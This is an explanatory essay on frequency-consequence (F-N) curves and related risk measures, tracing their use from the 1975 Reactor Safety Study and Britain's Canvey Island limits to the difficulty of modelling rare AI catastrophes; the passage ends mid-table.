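# Frequency-consequence curves and other ways of presenting the risk of rare AI catastrophes

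## What an average hides and a frequency-consequence curve shows

A frequency-consequence curve shows how many events of a given size or larger an analyst expects a hazardous activity to cause each year. When the harm is measured in deaths, it is usually called an F-N curve, where F is the yearly frequency and N is the number of deaths. The American Reactor Safety Study of 1975 made these curves widely known, and analysts have since used them for chemical plants, dams, railways and road tunnels. Some regulators draw a limit on the graph and expect an activity's curve to stay below it.

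AI developers now face a similar demand. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls on developers of the most advanced models to estimate and model their products' "systemic" risks with state-of-the-art methods. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that the code does not define those methods and that the field has no consensus on what they are. Whether AI developers can use the older industries' methods depends on what goes into a frequency-consequence curve and what comes out of it.

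### Three activities with one average

Suppose a quarry kills one worker every year, a dam fails once a century on average and drowns 100 people each time, and a laboratory experiment has a one-in-a-million chance each year of killing a million people. Multiplying each death toll by its frequency gives one death a year in all three cases. Statisticians call this figure the expected value. Engineers who count deaths within a given population call it the potential loss of life, the term Haugen and Rausand use in their lecture slides *Risk Assessment*.

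A decision-maker who sees only "one death a year" cannot tell the quarry from the laboratory, and the difference matters for almost any decision. Over thirty years the quarry will kill thirty people. The dam has about a 26% chance of failing at least once in that time, so the most likely toll is zero and the next most likely is a hundred. The laboratory will almost certainly have killed nobody. An inspector can try a new blasting rule at the quarry and see within some years whether it worked. The dam's owner cannot test a safety measure this way, because most dams with this failure rate would go thirty years without failing, and for the laboratory no practical length of record would be enough. Preparations also differ, because an ambulance service can cope with one casualty a year but no hospital system can take in a million at once.

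The average is also awkward to use in a budget. Haugen and Rausand observe in *Risk acceptance criteria* that the cost of a safety measure is certain, while the benefit calculated from an average will never occur in that form. Either the accident happens, typically with very large losses, or it does not and the owner has only paid for the measure. They conclude that decision-makers may need to look at maximum losses as well as expected ones.

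TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, a chapter of a Dutch engineering textbook, grants that the expected value precisely quantifies the risk of a set of scenarios. But it doesn't show how large the probabilities and consequences are, or how much each scenario contributes. Keeping the scenarios separate preserves that information. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, defined risk as a "set of triplets", each made up of something that can happen, how likely it is and what harm follows. An F-N curve is a way of drawing such a set.

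### From a list of accidents to a curve

Suppose an industry can have accidents of four sizes, with the frequencies in the second column below. The numbers are invented and chosen to make the arithmetic easy.

| Deaths in the accident, n | Accidents a year with exactly n deaths | Accidents a year with n or more deaths, F(n) | Average deaths a year from this size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1111 | 0.1 |
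| 10 | 0.01 | 0.0111 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.001 | 0.0011 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.1 |

Each entry in the third column is the sum of the frequencies in its row and all the rows below it. Accidents with 1,000 or more deaths happen 0.0001 times a year. Accidents with 100 or more deaths include those, so their frequency is 0.001 + 0.0001 = 0.0011, or about once in 900 years. The same method gives 0.0111 for ten or more deaths and 0.1111 for one or more. These values form a staircase that descends to the right when plotted against n. It can run flat but never rise, because every accident that kills at least 100 people also kills at least ten.

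Linear axes would make the graph hard to read. On a sheet one metre square, the ten-death accidents would be one centimetre from the left edge, and the step for 1,000 deaths would be less than a millimetre above the bottom. Analysts therefore use logarithmic scales, on which every factor of ten takes up the same length.

The last column of the table adds up to 0.4 deaths a year, a quarter from each size of accident. Adding up F(n) for every whole number n from 1 to 1,000 gives the same total. F(1) is 0.1111, the nine values from 2 to 10 add 0.0999, the ninety from 11 to 100 add 0.099, and the nine hundred from 101 to 1,000 add 0.09. The totals match because an accident with ten deaths is counted once in each value from F(1) to F(10), ten times in all, which is its weight in the average. On ordinary axes the sum is the area under the staircase. Logarithmic axes distort areas, and London Reconnections'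 *Transport vs other catastrophic risks* warns that readers will find the total hard to judge by eye, so it is better to compute it.

A short record can also mislead. If accidents happen independently and at a steady rate, about 72% of thirty-year records from this industry would contain no accident that killed more than one person. An analyst who averaged such a record would estimate roughly 0.1 deaths a year, a quarter of the true figure.

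It matters whether the points on a curve come from records or from calculation. The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace-safety regulator, used records of fatal rail, road and air accidents from 1967 to 2001 to draw the curves in *Transport fatal accidents and FN-curves*. For road tunnels, *Calculation of the F-N Curve and the Expected Damage Value* (Borghetti, Cerean and colleagues, 2019) starts from accident scenarios and assigns each a frequency and a number of deaths. Both kinds of curve can appear on one chart. *Societal fatality risk levels*, a Charles Sturt University course page, shows several American hazards together and cautions that the nuclear power curve is calculated, because the United States has had no nuclear accident with 100 or 1,000 deaths, while the other curves are based on actual events. Most curves for rare disasters are calculated at the right-hand end,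 which shows the most severe events and is the part of interest.

### Drawing a limit

Engineers who planned a petrochemical store on soft, earthquake-prone ground at Tokyo Bay had to convince a regulator that a spill was unlikely enough. According to TU Delft's *Risk Curve*, they plotted the store's risk beside that of existing engineering works around the world and argued that what society already put up with elsewhere should do here too. (The chart had a scale for money as well as one for deaths; the method works for any harm that one can count.)

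A criterion line makes the comparison formal. Evans and Høj (2023), in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*, write it as

C(n) = L / n^a.

L is the highest tolerable frequency of accidents with at least one death, and the exponent a determines how quickly the tolerable frequency falls as the number of deaths grows. Taking logarithms gives log C(n) = log L − a log n, which is a straight line with slope −a on the F-N diagram. An activity passes if F(n) is no higher than C(n) at every n, and fails otherwise.

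With L = 0.2 and a = 1, the invented industry passes because its curve runs at about half the limit. The line permits 0.2, 0.02, 0.002 and 0.0002 accidents a year with 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 or more deaths, respectively. With a = 2 and the same L, the line permits only 0.0000002 accidents a year with 1,000 or more deaths, and the industry's curve is 500 times higher than that.

The quarry, the dam and the laboratory all lie on a line with a slope of minus 1. Frequency times deaths is the same at every point on such a line, as Høj notes in his slides *F-N Criterion lines*, and TU Delft's *Safety Standards* calls that slope risk neutral. If the limit were instead a line through the quarry with a slope of minus 2, the dam would fail 100 times too often, and the laboratory's one-in-a-million chance would be a million times too high. The steeper line expresses catastrophe aversion, the view that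 one accident with 100 deaths is worse than 100 accidents with one death each. Analysts disagree about whether large accidents deserve this extra weight, and Evans and Verlander (1997), in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, reject judging risk by any such line as inconsistent.

The choice between plotting "exactly n" deaths and "n or more" can change whether a risk passes. The US Bureau of Reclamation plots the frequencies of single events on what engineers call an f-N chart, whereas most authorities that use risk figures in dam safety use cumulative F-N charts. *Tolerability of societal risk criteria*, an article in a journal for dam engineers, works through two examples of the effect. The invented industry is another example. If the line has L = 0.1 and a = 1, each of the industry's four accident sizes passes when taken alone, because it lies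 exactly on the line, but the cumulative curve fails because it lies 11% above the line at one death and at ten.

### One person's risk, society's risk and the band between two lines

F-N diagrams show societal risk, the risk that one event kills many people. Individual risk is the yearly chance that a particular person dies. TU Delft computes it as the probability of an accident times the probability that the accident kills that person. Regulators in various fields cap it at between one in 10,000 and one in a million a year.

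Individual risk and societal risk can diverge in either direction. In TU Delft's example, a car's technical failures have a one-in-100,000 chance of killing its driver each year. That means an average of one death every hundred years if there are 1,000 cars on the road and 100 deaths a year if there are ten million, although each driver's risk is the same. These deaths happen one at a time, so they would appear only at the far left of an F-N diagram. A fuel depot beside a stadium is the opposite case. If the depot has a one-in-10,000 chance of exploding each year and a season-ticket holder spends 1% of the year in the stands, her individual risk is one in a million a year, at the strict end of the usual limits. But there is also a one-in-a-million chance each year that the depot will explode during a match, which may kill 20,000 people. A cap on individual risk does not prevent this, which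 is the main reason for also having a criterion for societal risk.

Regulators often use two lines instead of one. In the scheme that the consultancy Risktec describes, a risk above the upper line is unjustifiable except in extraordinary circumstances, and a risk below the lower line is broadly acceptable and needs no further reduction. Between the lines, operators must make the risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). Near the upper line they may stop only when a further measure is impracticable or its cost is grossly disproportionate to the gain, but near the lower line they may stop when the cost merely exceeds the gain. A risk between the lines is tolerable, which Haugen and Rausand distinguish from acceptable. People live with a tolerable risk for the sake of some benefit, but keep it under review and reduce it when they can.

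In an invented case, a measure that eliminated the 1,000-death accidents in the table would prevent an average of 0.1 deaths a year, or three over thirty years. Haugen and Rausand give 25 million Norwegian kroner as the value of a prevented death in Norwegian transport, so the measure would be worth 75 million. They also report that the Health and Safety Executive wants a multiplication factor of ten for risks close to the upper limit, which would raise the figure to 750 million. If the measure cost 200 million, an operator would have to adopt it if its risk were just under the upper line, but not if it were near the lower line. This calculation is only an illustration, since it mixes a Norwegian price with a British rule. It does show that anyone weighing a safety measure against its cost still has to use the average, which the curve was supposed to supplement.

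### Frequency, probability and two kinds of uncertainty

F is a frequency, the expected number of events per year, so unlike a probability it can be larger than 1. For independent accidents at a steady rate, the probability of at least one in a year is 1 − e^(−F), so the frequency of 0.1111 in the table corresponds to a probability of about 10.5%. For very rare events the two numbers are nearly equal, and writers use them interchangeably. TU Delft's worked example uses probabilities, and has to assume that its two accidents cannot both happen so that the chances of 10 deaths (0.01), 100 deaths (0.001) and no deaths (0.989) add up to one.

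A more serious mistake is to confuse two kinds of uncertainty. Someone who knew the dam's failure rate exactly would still not know in which year it would fail. This uncertainty, due to chance, is called aleatory, and the F-N curve displays it. Usually the rate itself is also not known exactly. This is epistemic uncertainty, which more data or a better model can reduce.

*Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) uses an event that has never happened to illustrate the problem. A frequentist, who equates probability with observed frequency, may put its probability at zero, while a Bayesian starts from a prior belief and always arrives at something above zero. If there have been no accidents in thirty years, for example, the observed yearly frequency is 0. A Bayesian who began by holding every yearly probability between 0 and 1 equally plausible would now estimate about 3%.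 A frequentist could also report the upper 95% confidence limit, which is 9.5%. The record can't settle which figure to use. A cautious regulator would work with the upper limit, while one who wants to spare companies needless rules might prefer a low estimate.

Estimates of the same risk can differ even when there is plenty of data. Evans compared his estimates of deaths in British train collisions, derailments and overruns with those from the rail industry's own Safety Risk Model. Both sets of estimates fell over the long term, but the industry's were consistently higher. An F-N diagram should show both, either as separate curves or as a band. Merging them can hide important information, just as averaging over accidents can. If one expert puts the chance of a disaster at one in 100 a year and another at one in a million, the mean is about one in 200, and a reader who sees only the mean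 will not learn that the experts differ by a factor of 10,000.

### The same information in boxes

Organisations that find a curve too laborious often use a risk matrix, a grid with classes of likelihood on one side and classes of severity on the other. A matrix is one kind of risk index, the term MacKenzie (2015) uses in *Summarizing Risk Using Risk Measures and Risk Indices* for a summary that reduces a risk to a single number or category. His examples include letter grades for American infrastructure and the colour code once used for the terrorist threat. Britain's National Risk Register of 2025 uses a matrix to compare threats as different as pandemics and cyberattacks. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) classes risk matrices as semi-quantitative because they attach numbers to qualitative judgements.

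The boxes in a risk matrix are coarse. One box might cover accidents with 10 to 99 deaths that happen between once in 100 and once in 1,000 years. An accident with 12 deaths every 900 years would fall into it, and so would one with 95 deaths every 110 years, although the second kills about 65 times as many people on average. A matrix also doesn't add up the frequencies of different events, as an F-N curve does. Ten different ways of killing 100 people, each expected once in 5,000 years, would appear as ten entries in a "rare" box, while an F-N curve would show 100 deaths or more once in 500 years. TU Delft notes that a matrix usually ignores the cumulative effect of several possible events. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023), which surveys techniques that AI developers might borrow, lists F-N diagrams as a special case of the risk matrix that focuses on fatalities. That description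 leaves out the adding of frequencies, which makes it possible to test a whole activity against a limit.

### Why AI is a hard case

A flood modeller can check a curve against flood records. Jackson and colleagues, who report on a workshop with 22 experts, write that AI risk modellers have no such check, because the catastrophes they model have not occurred and near misses are poorly documented. An AI curve would therefore have no counts to support its right end, which covers catastrophes. Its left end would rest on records of smaller incidents, which are incomplete because developers tend to report successes more readily than failures, and the usual databases of software vulnerabilities do not note whether AI played a part in an attack.

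Reactor engineers also lacked records of large accidents, so they worked from lists of things that could go wrong. Such a list is harder to draw up for a general-purpose system in an open-ended environment. *Dark Speculation* (2025) distinguishes cases where analysts can name the events but not assign probabilities to them from cases where they cannot even conceive of all the relevant events. Each overlooked scenario leaves its frequency out of F(n), so an incomplete list gives a curve that is too low, other things being equal. Participants in the workshop suspected that many current methods yield lower bounds for this reason, which can show that an activity breaks a limit but not that it complies with one.

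Errors also arise within the scenarios. Most current risk models treat the steps of an attack as independent. Jackson and colleagues consider this rarely justified, because an AI model that is good at one step tends to be good at the others. If an attack has three steps that each succeed one time in ten, the whole attack succeeds one time in a thousand when the steps are independent, but close to one time in ten when a single underlying ability decides all three.

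An annual frequency is also harder to estimate for AI than for dams. A hundred dams of one type, observed for thirty years, give 3,000 dam-years of experience with roughly the same object. AI developers replace or alter their systems within months, and attackers and defenders adapt in the meantime. Jackson and colleagues describe most existing risk models as snapshots of one attack against one assumed defence. Modellers can add changes over time, but this requires more parameters that nobody can estimate well. They can also rebuild the model often, but the workshop's participants thought the field had too few resources for that. Companies have mostly based their limits on model capabilities, which are easier to observe. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), they tie safeguards to these capabilities as a proxy for the likelihood and severity of harm.

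The scale of the possible harm is a further problem. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) counts a risk as catastrophic when it involves, for example, several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order. A logarithmic axis can show death tolls of that size, since the range from one death to the whole living population is a little under ten powers of ten. But *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) notes that in a standard safety assessment even a negligible chance of existential catastrophe would make the severity term appear infinite. Taken literally, this would make the expected loss infinite at any probability above zero, so one chance in ten would look no worse than one in a trillion. If one counts only people now alive, the loss is finite, and a yearly chance of one in a million comes to about 8,000 expected deaths a year. That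 figure depends entirely on the probability, which can only be a degree of belief, not an observed frequency, because the event can happen only once and would leave no one to record it.

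## Nuclear power: the Reactor Safety Study of 1975 and what followed

Without using probabilities, early reactor designers picked a set of severe accidents that a plant had to survive, built in wide margins and treated anything worse as not credible. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* describes this approach as conservative and qualitative. WASH-740, an official American report of 1957, estimated an upper limit on the harm from a large accident but gave no probability. According to *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978), nobody at the time thought it possible to estimate one.

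In 1967 F. R. Farmer, a British safety engineer, proposed judging reactors by a line on a graph that plotted the frequency of radioactive releases against their size. A reactor passed if its large releases were rare enough to stay under the line. Every accident had a place on the graph, so nobody had to sort accidents into credible and incredible ones any more. Planners could also use the line to choose sites. Beattie (1975) calculated the highest risk that a hypothetical reactor conforming to the line would pose to any member of the population, and suggested that this risk would be negligible.

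Farmer's line limits releases of radioactive material rather than deaths. The same cloud may drift out to sea or settle on a city, so drawing an F-N curve also requires data on the weather and the number of people downwind.

### From a broken pipe to a curve of deaths

The *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known by its report number WASH-1400, estimated how often accidents would happen at the large water-cooled reactors then in use in the United States and how many deaths they would cause. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published it nine months after the agency was established. Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology directed the work, which involved 60 people over three years and cost about four million dollars. About 50 of the reactors were running, and none had melted its fuel in some 200 reactor-years, so the team had to calculate the frequency of such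 accidents from the frequencies of smaller failures.

It did this with two kinds of diagram. An event tree begins with a failure inside the plant, such as a broken cooling pipe, and branches at each safety system, which either works or fails. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pipe breaks once in 1,000 reactor-years, that the emergency cooling then fails one time in 100 and that the containment building fails early one time in ten. Multiplying along the worst branch gives one large release in a million reactor-years. (Models of AI-assisted cyberattacks borrow this structure.)

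The "one time in 100" comes from a fault tree, which starts from the failed system and works backwards to the causes. If either of two pumps can cool the core and each fails to start one time in 20, both will fail one time in 400, as long as the failures are independent. If the pumps also share a power supply that fails three times in 400, cooling will fail about four times in 400, or one in 100. An analyst who overlooked the shared supply would get a quarter of the correct figure. Rasmussen's team used data on pumps, pipes and valves in its fault trees, and on the mistakes of operators and maintenance crews.

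Adding up all the branches gave an estimate of one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years. To estimate deaths, the team combined release sizes with weather records from reactor sites and census data, which gave 140,000 combinations. The study predicted that a single plant would have an accident with ten or more deaths once in 3 million years, 100 or more once in 10 million and 1,000 or more once in 100 million. The worst case was 3,300 deaths, with a probability of about one in a billion a year. These figures imply that about one melt in 150 would kill ten or more people, and the study's most likely death toll for a melt was below one.

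The study's summary then set 100 reactors, the number expected by about 1980, beside other hazards.

| Type of event in the United States | 100 or more deaths | 1,000 or more deaths |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Air crash | once in 2 years | once in 2,000 years |
| Fire | once in 7 years | once in 200 years |
| Explosion | once in 16 years | once in 120 years |
| Toxic gas | once in 100 years | once in 1,000 years |
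| Hurricane | once in 5 years | once in 25 years |
| Earthquake | once in 20 years | once in 50 years |
| Meteorite | once in 100,000 years | once in 1 million years |
| 100 reactors | once in 100,000 years | once in 1 million years |

The study's table gives reactors the same risk as meteorites. The summary lists dam failures among the accidents that are much more likely than a reactor disaster and can be at least as deadly. It also states that non-nuclear events are about 10,000 times more likely than reactor accidents to kill large numbers of people. The table roughly supports this, since its four man-made hazards together cause an accident with 1,000 deaths once in 67 years, 15,000 times as often as reactors.

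According to notes under the charts, the true frequency of reactor accidents might be five times higher or lower than plotted, and that of the largest disasters on record might be five times higher or twenty times lower. The team thus claimed to know the frequency of reactor accidents that had never happened more precisely than the frequency of the largest recorded disasters.

### Errors in the calculation

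Morris Udall, who chaired the House committee that dealt with nuclear energy, wrote to the NRC with misgivings about the study, especially its summary. In July 1977 the commission set up a review group under Harold Lewis, a professor at the University of California at Santa Barbara, and deliberately included past critics and defenders of the study. The group could not tell whether the estimated probability of a core melt was too high or too low, but it was certain that the error margins, given as a factor of five, were too narrow. It declined to suggest a better factor.

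Failures with a common cause were the hardest problem. In one calculation, the team estimated the probability that three neighbouring control rods, which shut the reactor down, would all fail. A single rod failed about one time in 10,000. If the failures are independent, all three fail one time in a trillion. If the other two rods also fail in one of every 100 rod failures, all three fail one time in a million. The team treated these results as lower and upper bounds and took their geometric mean, one in a billion. An ordinary average would have given one in two million, 500 times as much, and the data gave no reason to prefer either method. The reviewers wrote that the arbitrariness of the procedure "boggles the mind".

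NRC staff later found a better way to estimate shutdown failures. The shutdown system at a reactor of American design in Germany had turned out to be out of order during a test. The staff counted one such failure in 659 reactor-years and assumed that monthly testing would reveal it after two weeks. At that rate, the system would be unavailable about six times in 100,000 when needed, which is four to five times the study's estimate.

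Other errors had less to do with missing data. In March 1975 a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama disabled seven of eleven pressure relief valves early on and the remaining four after five and a half hours. The valves ran on compressed air from a common tank, and those four failed because the tank was empty. An appendix to the study instead assumed that they fail at random, after five and a half hours on average, and calculated a 63% chance that they would have failed sooner, when the danger would have been greater. The reviewers noted that, by the same reasoning, a car that has just gone 250 miles on a full tank has about a 15% chance of going 500 on the next.

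The fire also raised the question of whether the study was complete, because the study had not presented fire as an important way for accidents to start. The reviewers doubted its conclusion that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people added almost nothing to the risk. They observed that no list of accident sequences can be complete in the mathematical sense, so analysts have to show that whatever they leave out adds little to the risk. Some reviewers thought that unidentified sequences might multiply the estimate by a small factor at most, but another, the Princeton physicist Frank von Hippel, doubted that anyone could show with high confidence that the risk of a meltdown was far below the limit set by experience.

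The estimated death tolls were also uncertain. Rasmussen's team assumed that hospitals across the country would give careful supportive treatment to everyone who received a high radiation dose. With minimal treatment, about three times as many would die. The reviewers found the assumption plausible but noted that nobody had properly planned or demonstrated such an effort.

Some errors made reactors look more dangerous than they were. The study gave little credit for improvisation by operators, although improvisation had saved the reactor at Browns Ferry. The team also "smoothed" its results by adding to each class of release 10% of the probability of the neighbouring classes, which raised the total. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, which compares the Lewis report with earlier reviews by the electricity industry's research institute, concludes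 that the study's mean was most likely 12 times too high. This review, which was much friendlier to the industry, disagreed about the direction of the error but agreed that the study overstated its precision, finding the error bars too small by a factor of 13.

### Errors in the presentation

The summary's comparison with meteorites would have been flawed even if the calculations had been perfect, because its charts counted only people who would die soon after the accident and cancers appeared separately. At a frequency of one in a million per reactor-year, the curve shows fewer than ten early deaths. For the same frequency, a later table gives 170 additional cancers a year among ten million exposed people, most of them spread over a few decades. If that rate lasted thirty years, there would be about 5,000 cases. The summary correctly noted that these would be hard to detect among the 17,000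 cancers a year that this population would have anyway. They would still occur, however, and air crashes and fires cause no comparable number of delayed cases.

The study also reported medians without adequate warning, and some readers took them for means. The median of the distributions it used is always lower than the mean, so these readers thought the team was predicting fewer failures than it was. Lewis and colleagues found it very hard to follow any one calculation in the main report from beginning to end. Most politicians and members of the public read only the summary, which the reviewers called a poor description of the report. Lewis told the commission that the summary was a public statement that reactors were safe, and that it should not have been attached to the study.

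On 18 January 1979, the NRC's chairman sent Congress a policy statement on the study (Hendrie, 1979). On the presentation of the risk, the NRC withdrew "any explicit or implicit past endorsement" of the study's summary. On the calculation, it said it did not regard the study's estimate of the overall risk as reliable, though it had praised that estimate in 1975 as objective and meaningful.

The NRC kept the method, however. The review group had judged event trees and fault trees sound and recommended that regulators use them more. *Staff Actions Regarding Risk Assessment Review Group Report* (Chilk, 1979) allowed the staff to use these techniques to rank accident sequences or compare designs, but not to make the study's probabilities the main basis of any decision. If the staff showed the study's curves beside those for other hazards, they also had to show the wide uncertainty in the study's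 estimates.

### A family of curves

The staff now needed a way to draw that uncertainty, and Kaplan and Garrick provided one in the same 1981 paper that defined risk as a set of triplets. Giving a triplet's likelihood as a single number implies that the analyst knows it exactly. Kaplan and Garrick therefore gave each frequency its own probability distribution, which expresses how strongly the evidence supports each possible value. Analysts use Bayes' theorem to update the distribution as new evidence comes in. The result is a family of curves, one for each level of confidence. The analyst is 95% sure that the true frequency is no higher than the 95th-percentile curve. Kaplan and Garrick also added a catch-all scenario for everything missing from the list. This makes it clear that the list is incomplete, but analysts still have to estimate the scenario's frequency.

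The following table is an invented example with yearly frequencies. Uncertainty usually grows with the size of the accident, and here the 95th percentile is about three times the median in the first row, ten times in the second and thirty times in the third.

| Deaths in the accident | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 or more | 1 in 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 330 | 1 in 800 |
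| 100 or more | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 3,800 |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 3 million | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 3,300 | 1 in 12,000 |

The means are calculated from the log-normal distribution, which Rasmussen's team used for nearly everything. In this distribution, the logarithm of the frequency follows a bell curve. If the 95th percentile is k times the median, the standard deviation of the logarithm is σ = ln k / 1.645, and the mean is the median times e^(σ²/2). The mean is therefore 1.25 times the median for k = 3, 2.7 times for k = 10 and 8.5 times for k = 30. It exceeds the median because high values raise it far more than low values lower it. In the last row, two thirds of the mean comes from the highest 5% of the possible frequencies.

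Suppose that a regulator sets a criterion line with a slope of minus 1 at three times the median curve. The activity passes easily on its median. On its mean, it passes at 10 and 100 deaths but is nearly three times over the limit at 1,000. The analyst can still truthfully claim about 70% confidence that the frequency of such accidents is below the line. If the rule doesn't specify which curve has to stay under the line, whoever draws the graph can decide whether the activity passes. There is a good case for using the mean, because it is what one should use for the probability of an accident next year, given current knowledge and uncertainty.

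For a given median, a wider uncertainty band therefore raises the mean. If the median is one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years, the mean is one in 12,400 with an error factor of five and one in 2,400 with an error factor of thirty. If the band is too narrow, the expected number of accidents will be too low even when the median is right. None of the curves accounts for errors in the model itself, which matter most when the calculated probabilities are very small.

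### The accident record

Ten weeks after the NRC's statement, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania melted part of its core. The NRC staff had counted 659 reactor-years of operation for American and foreign light-water reactors, the type in the study. At the study's rate of one melt in 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of at least one melt in that time is about 3%, which gives a rough idea of how surprising the accident was. But one accident is too few to estimate a rate precisely. The 95% confidence interval runs from one melt in 120 reactor-years to one in 26,000, which just includes the study's figure. Stopping the count right after an accident also makes the rate look higher than it is.

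Decades of further operation have narrowed the range, but the answer now depends on how one counts the core melts. The study's rate would give 0.75 melts in 15,000 reactor-years, an illustrative round figure for all light-water reactors to date. Four cores have melted, one at Three Mile Island and three at Fukushima in 2011. If the four melts were independent, the chance of so many would be 0.7%, and one would have to reject the rate. If Fukushima counts as one event, because a single tsunami disabled all three reactors, the chance of two or more is 17%, which is unremarkable. The tsunami is the kind of common cause that the reviewers thought the study had handled badly. Rasmussen's team also expected later plants to be safer than those it analysed, which would make the actual number of melts look worse.

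None of this tests the part of the curve that people worried about. At the predicted rate, 15,000 reactor-years would produce an average of 0.005 accidents with ten or more early deaths, and light-water reactors have had none. If the true rate were a hundred times higher, the chance of seeing no such accidents would still be 61%. Chernobyl, where radiation killed more than ten people within months in 1986, doesn't test this part of the curve either, because the study did not cover its type of Soviet reactor.

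Regulators can learn more from operating history by counting near misses, known as precursors. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* summarises a report on them that the NRC published in 1982. Analysts for the 1982 report screened 19,400 event reports from 1969 to 1979, examined 529 closely and found 169 precursors, 52 of them significant. For each of the 52, they estimated how close the plant had come to core damage. Three Mile Island ranked first, at 100%, and Browns Ferry second. Fifty-two events are much better evidence than one meltdown, although the estimate for each near miss again comes from a model.

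The study was better at ranking dangers than at measuring them. It had identified small leaks of coolant, unplanned shutdowns and human error as important contributors to the risk. Six months before Three Mile Island, Lewis and colleagues complained that the NRC's research and regulation did not adequately reflect this finding. The accident began with an unplanned shutdown. A valve then stuck open and let coolant escape, and the operators misread the situation. The American Nuclear Society credits the study with identifying the weaknesses that led to the accident. An event tree can show which failures matter most even if all its frequencies are off by the same factor, but comparing the risk with that from meteorites requires the frequencies to be right.

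### A target for new reactors

American regulation of advanced reactors has since returned to something close to Farmer's line. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, included a frequency-consequence target in its guidance NEI 18-04, and the NRC endorsed the approach in Regulatory Guide 1.233. A developer plots the yearly frequency of each accident sequence against the radiation dose a person at the edge of the site would receive. Measuring harm as a dose avoids two of the disputes over the 1975 study, because nobody has to predict how many people live downwind or how well hospitals would treat them. But the plot alone cannot show societal risk, because it may look the same for a plant beside a city and one in a desert.

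Developers use the target to decide which accidents their safety case has to cover and which equipment must meet the strictest standards. Because they compare accident sequences with the target one at a time, the result depends on how they group the sequences. If a developer splits a sequence that lies above the target into ten variants, each a tenth as frequent, all ten may fall below it. Under the guidance, developers therefore group similar sequences into families and also check the plant's total risk against separate limits.

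The target does not determine whether a reactor can be licensed. White (2024) wrote *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* while the NRC was still drafting Part 53, a set of licensing rules meant to suit any reactor technology. A key question, he wrote, was how the commission could meet its legal standard of "reasonable assurance" effectively and efficiently. That standard contains no number, so the NRC has to judge how much a plot of frequencies and doses can prove.

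## Britain: a limit line for accidents with many deaths, and the charge of inconsistency

The American target for reactors leaves out the number of people living nearby, which was the main problem on Canvey Island in the Thames estuary. Hansard (1975), the official report of Parliament, records the local MP describing 31,500 people living on 4,400 acres beside the country's largest methane store and up to 121 million gallons of flammable and toxic material. Two planned refineries would triple that amount. Both roads off the island met at a single roundabout.

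A public inquiry in early 1975 recommended that the government withdraw permission for one of the refineries. As the MP recalled in a debate in Hansard (1978), the inquiry also called for an expert study of the total risk to the islanders from everything already there or planned. Inspectors who checked one plant at a time could not have assessed that total, because a dozen plants that each seem safe enough can together pose too much risk to one town.

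Two ministers requested the study in 1976, according to a parliamentary answer in Hansard (1978). Its analysts, from the Safety and Reliability Directorate of the UK Atomic Energy Authority, assessed oil and gas tanks for the Health and Safety Executive (HSE). *Lee's Loss Prevention in the Process Industries*, a standard handbook, calls the study the most comprehensive hazard assessment of non-nuclear installations in the United Kingdom.

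According to the IAEA Bulletin's *Respective Risks of Different Energy Sources*, the existing plants exposed a person on the island to an estimated yearly risk of death of 530 in a million, which improvements would cut to 130. With the proposed plants added, the risk would be 920 in a million without improvements and 140 with them. Improving the plants would therefore reduce the risk far more than refusing new ones. The government's summary in Hansard's *Canvey Island and Thurrock* (1979) is consistent with these estimates. HSE saw no need to close any plant if the owners made the recommended improvements, and it thought changes to the new developments could remove most of the risk they would add.

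A second report followed in 1981. Parliament discussed the findings, and ministers judged the risk, after improvements, to be just tolerable. HSE later used this judgement about one island to set limits for other places.

### From one island to a national limit

HSE's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988, revised in 1992) describes the first step towards a limit line, taken by a government advisory committee that was studying the transport of dangerous substances and needed a benchmark for ports. The committee took the risk in the second Canvey report as the most that a local community should bear, and expressed it as a one in 5,000 chance per year of an accident with 500 deaths. It then drew a criterion line through this point with a slope of minus 1, which gives large accidents no extra weight.

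The committee also considered how much risk a port posed for the amount of dangerous cargo it handled. It set a "scrutiny level" for each port by dividing the Canvey risk by the tonnage of dangerous substances handled at Canvey, then multiplying by the port's own tonnage. A port with a tenth of Canvey's tonnage would have a scrutiny level of a tenth of Canvey's risk. If its actual risk were half of Canvey's, it would meet the limit but be five times as dangerous per tonne as Canvey, so it would deserve a closer look. The committee also calculated a scrutiny level for Britain as a whole, but could not decide whether a risk above that level would be intolerable.

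HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) set the limit that is usually quoted, under which an accident that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency is more than one in 5,000 a year. HSE again gave Canvey as the basis, but the new limit was stricter than the committee's, which allowed the same frequency for ten times as many deaths (500). HSE did not explain the difference at the time.

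One point does not make a line. In HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for inspectors of major chemical sites and since withdrawn, HSE assumed a slope of minus 1 through the 50-death point. On such a line, deaths times frequency is constant, so L = 50 × 1/5,000 = 0.01 and

C(n) = 0.01 / n.

The guidance puts the boundary of the broadly acceptable region about a hundred times lower, at 0.0001 / n.

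| Deaths in one accident | Intolerable if more often than | Broadly acceptable if rarer than |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 or more | once in 1,000 years | once in 100,000 years |
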